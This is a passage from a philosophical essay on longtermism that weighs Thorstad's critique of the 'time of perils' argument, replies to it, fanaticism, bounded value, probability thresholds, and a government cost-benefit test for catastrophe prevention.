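The part before the plus sign is always less than one century. After the plus sign, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. So the gain can be large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The next table again gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one, with a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period.

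| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasted two centuries and the risk afterwards were one in ten million per century, the same cut would be worth about 160,000 centuries. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend has good reason to be careful. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had.

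Thorstad thinks the arguments for a short dangerous period are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but doesn't explain how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Uniting all countries, for instance, would give the government of each large country at most about 20 times as many people to care about. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over a century at only one in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. A planet a few months' travel away would offer little protection from an engineered disease or a hostile AI.

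The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so a society that divides its resources well will spend more and more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. He objects that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the risk, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Countries also don't divide their resources well, because each would like the others to pay for safety. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting one capable system in charge of every risk.

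### Why the argument can't easily have both

The argument for postponing moral reflection holds only if the future is vast, so that little is lost by waiting, and if further work keeps producing worthwhile cuts in risk. Thorstad's models suggest that these two conditions are rarely both met.

Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century, or about 0.22% per year. Humanity can then expect to last roughly another 450 years. Losing a year means losing 1/450 of the future, and a one-point cut in risk justifies a delay of four and a half years instead of ten million. Safety work that removed all of a year's risk would only just make up for losing that year. If reflection would double the value of each year, postponing it by a year loses half as much, but the safety work must still remove about half of that year's risk to make up for the delay.

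Safety work might reduce existential risk only for as long as it continues. People would then have to choose between reflecting now and never reflecting. If a century of reflection carried a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, it would be worth it only if it made the future more than 25% better.

Now suppose the risk falls to a low level and stays there. The future is then vast, so safety work during the dangerous period is worth a great deal. But once the danger has passed, the Simple Model applies again with the new, lower risk, and safety work that protects only the century in which it is done is worth at most the value of one century. People who were right to put safety first until then no longer have an astronomical reason to do so.

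One combination of assumptions does support the argument no matter how long the work has gone on. Suppose each year of safety work lowers the yearly risk by 1% of its current level, and the reduction lasts after the work stops. If the yearly risk starts at 0.2%, humanity can expect to last about 500 years, and one more year of work adds about five years to that. After 1,000 years of work, humanity can expect to last more than 11 million years, and another year of work adds over 100,000. Waiting looks like the better choice every year, by a growing margin, as with the version of Pollock's wine that improves without limit. The earlier rule that a fixed loss from delay always ends the wait doesn't apply, because each year of delay uses up a smaller share of a future that keeps getting longer.

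Even this wait should end if nothing can survive beyond a fixed date. If that date is a billion years away, people should stop waiting after about 3,000 years. The wait also ends if some risk can't be removed, such as Bostrom's example of a vacuum change that starts in a distant galaxy. And the case for waiting assumes that people today can make every later century safer. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded now to prevent disasters will still have successors in millions of years.

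### Replies to Thorstad

In the May 2025 forum post *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether leading longtermists had answered Thorstad. Philip Trammell replied that others had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers before Thorstad wrote it. His example, however, was a different paper, about whether giving money to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long run than the best health charity does in the short run. Ryan Greenblatt thought a very large future population wasn't vanishingly unlikely, partly because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no clear group opposes them.

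Vasco Grilo took Thorstad's side in the same discussion. He thought the easiest way to lower the risk of extinction in 2025 was to postpone extinction until 2026, not until people had settled the universe. If so, lowering the risk in one year saves very little of the future.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that even if the risk of extinction were constant, it might be much lower than 0.1% per year. It cites Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. On that view, the chance of a vast future isn't tiny, so the case for safety work today doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities.

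The main reply is that a small chance of lasting safety is enough to make the value astronomical. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other 99% looks like. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point with figures in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would get there after escaping one disaster. Preventing that disaster is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if lasting safety were certain to follow. Even after that reduction, if Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, cutting risk by 10^-20 would be worth 10^26 lives in expectation.

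Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), answers that people can always name another unlikely scenario with enormous stakes. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols endlessly, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^-100. The version of the time of perils that makes the future vast requires risk to be 10–20% this century, to fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then to stay low for a million or a billion years. He sees no reason to start from a 1% probability that all of these strong claims are true together.

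He adds that the value of safety falls each time longtermists use this reply. If they defend five assumptions by giving each a 1% chance, conditional on the others, they divide that value by 10^10. On Bostrom's lower figure, cutting the risk by 10^-8 would then be worth a hundredth of a life instead of 100 million lives. On his higher figure, it would still be worth 10^34 lives, so the answer depends heavily on how large a future one allows.

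Chappell replied in the comments that the time of carols isn't remotely as credible as the time of perils. He had meant only to correct an inference in Thorstad's paper, which called the case for the time of perils inconclusive as though that settled the matter. Chappell is right that an unproven hypothesis can still dominate an expected value. But his reply supports doing safety work now, not forever. In the scenario that makes the future vast, risk falls to almost nothing and stays there, so people soon run out of worthwhile ways to reduce it.

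Bentham's Bulldog also replies that even if every civilisation in space destroyed itself after 10,000 years, each might create enormous value in that time. Safety would then be valuable, but each year of delay would lose one part in 10,000 of the total. In the earlier model, this would shorten the wait before people should start reflecting even more, to about 200 years, whether risk falls quickly or slowly.

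### Fanaticism

Cutting existential risk by a thousandth in a year does not involve unusually small probabilities. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, compare such choices with wearing a helmet on a 35-mile cycle ride, which carries about a one in a million chance of death. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. But the probabilities become far smaller in the later years of an endless wait. On the faster of the two earlier risk curves, another year's work after 10,000 years lowers the risk by only about 2 × 10^-47.

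To care about a cut that small, someone would have to accept fanaticism, the view that any chance of getting a good, however small, is better than a modest good for certain if the first good is large enough. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. A 10^-20 chance of saving 10^30 lives then beats saving a billion lives for certain, because it saves ten billion lives in expectation.

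Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a story about a dying man to show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. The man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap again multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. The man makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

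The man can respond in only three ways. He can accept every swap, which is fanaticism. He can refuse one, which means turning down a slightly riskier prize however much better it is. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Or he can say that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last isn't better than the first, which makes his preferences circular, like the self-torturer's. Someone with such preferences might prefer each year's delay of reflection to starting at once and still prefer starting now to never starting, but couldn't use them to rank all the possible dates.

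Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He compares a donation that will certainly save one person from malaria with one to speculative physics research, which has a tiny chance of making vast numbers of blissful lives possible in the far future. Most people would choose the malaria charity. But he argues that anyone who always does so must, at some point, let a tiny drop in probability outweigh any increase in the possible benefit. Their choice may also depend on things they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. They may even have to choose the certain good while knowing that they would prefer the gamble if they learned more about those things, whatever they learned.

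Fanaticism can make the wait for reflection absurdly long. Suppose people are 99.9% sure that the future will last a billion years and think there is a 0.1% chance that it will last 10^20 years. Its expected length is 10^17 years, so a year's delay loses only one part in 10^17. If risk falls by 1% of itself each year, they should wait about 3,200 years. If it follows the slower curve, 10% / (1 + 0.01t), they should wait about a billion years, which is almost certainly their whole future, to make a very unlikely longer future slightly safer.

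### A ceiling on value

One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value has an upper limit, an idea that also came up in support of Dichotomy. Suppose each further 100 million years closes half the remaining gap to that limit. A billion years then reaches 1 − 2^-10, or about 99.902%, of the limit. A civilisation sure of surviving a billion years should therefore refuse a gamble with a 0.1% chance of extinction, however long the future it would otherwise get, because the gamble can't be worth more than 99.9% of the limit. But refusing a future a trillion times longer to avoid a 0.1% risk seems far too cautious.

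If value has a limit, a 10^-47 cut in risk isn't worth much, but the case for reflection is no stronger. In this example the civilisation is so close to the limit that losing a year reduces total value by only about seven parts in a trillion, instead of one in a billion. Extinction would still destroy nearly all of it. The wait therefore grows from 1,400 to about 1,900 years if risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, and from 100,000 to about 1.2 million years on the slower curve. There is also less reason to reflect, because reflection that doubled the value of every year would raise the total by only about 0.1%.

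Safety work would end sooner if it were weighed against the wellbeing of living people. Suppose the whole future can be worth at most 1,000 times as much as the present century, and each year of safety work lowers people's wellbeing by 1% that year. That loss is one ten-millionth of the future's maximum value, so a year of work isn't worth doing if it cuts existential risk by less than one in ten million. The work should then end after about 920 years if risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, or about 9,900 years on the slower curve. After that, people could spend the time on moral reflection or something else.

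### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Thorstad lists three proposed thresholds: about 10^-5 from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician; 10^-6 from the mathematician Émile Borel; and 5 × 10^-16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Applying any of them to each year's cut in risk ends the wait for moral reflection, even when delay loses nothing. Without a threshold, the wait would never end in that case.

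| Cuts that people ignore | Wait if risk falls 1% of itself each year | Wait if R(t) = 10% / (1 + 0.01t) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 460 years | 900 years |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 690 years | 3,100 years |
| Below 5 in 10^16 | 2,800 years | 140 million years |

If each year of delay also loses one part in a billion, Monton's threshold makes no difference, because people should start reflecting long before they reach it.

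But the result depends on how people divide up their choices. With the threshold at one in a million, people who decide each year whether to continue would stop after about 690 years. If they decided a century at a time, each decision would concern a larger cut in risk, and they would stop after 1,200 years, although the danger would be the same. Dividing the work among people causes a similar problem. If a million workers together cut risk by one in 1,000 this year, each contributes one in a billion. Each could then ignore their own contribution and stay at home, so nobody would do work that everyone agrees is worthwhile.

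It's also hard to know when a probability is below the threshold. Bostrom points out that when an expert estimates a tiny risk, the chance of a hidden mistake can be much larger than the risk itself. Suppose experts put the remaining existential risk at one in a trillion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that their analysis is badly flawed, in which case the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Having a second team check the analysis could do more than another year of the same safety work.

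### The cost-benefit test

Governments already decide, without a theory of the far future, how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the usual method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% over the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade. On those estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

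They estimate that a set of measures against these dangers, including better vaccines, monitoring for new diseases and research on AI safety, would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these measures would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, that would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a saved life by how much people will pay to lower their own risk of death, and the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million. The benefit is therefore about $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years, which is still well above the cost. Americans alive today would gain about 80% of the years of life saved. With less cautious assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

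By the same method, if a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States, a one-in-a-million cut is worth about $650 million. Bostrom's cut of 10^-20 is worth less than a thousandth of a cent. A 0.1-point cut would not be worth $1 trillion to the United States alone, though several countries might sensibly share the cost.

Under this test, the date when safety work should end also hardly depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the United States spent $40 billion a year, the programme's average yearly cost, and each year's cut in risk were worth as much as in the figures above. If risk started at 10% and fell by 1% of its current level each year, the spending would stop being worth its cost after about 280 years, with the risk at 0.6%. On the slower curve, this would happen after about 300 years, with the risk at 2.5%. The earlier model gave waits of 1,400 and 100,000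 years respectively.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use this test because citizens wouldn't accept a policy that counted every possible future life. Such a policy could require high taxes, deep cuts to pensions and medical care, and closed colonies of people trained to rebuild civilisation. They also think it would make the world only slightly safer, because measures against the same danger overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease will escape and spread, and a 10% chance that it will then cause an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total by half a percentage point. Halving the other as well cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

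A longtermist can reply that cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is still enormously valuable if the future is vast. The cost-benefit test doesn't show otherwise, since it measures what living people are willing to pay, not what matters most. But someone who rejects fanaticism, or doubts that the future is vast, has less reason to go far beyond what the test supports.

Shulman and Thornley leave some room for concern about the far future. They would count what citizens are willing to pay for things that do little for people now alive. Their main example is refuges where survivors of a disaster could start again. If each American gave $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Moral reflection would also mostly benefit later generations, so governments could fund it on the same terms, alongside safety work and up to the amount citizens would pay,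 without first deciding that the world was safe enough.
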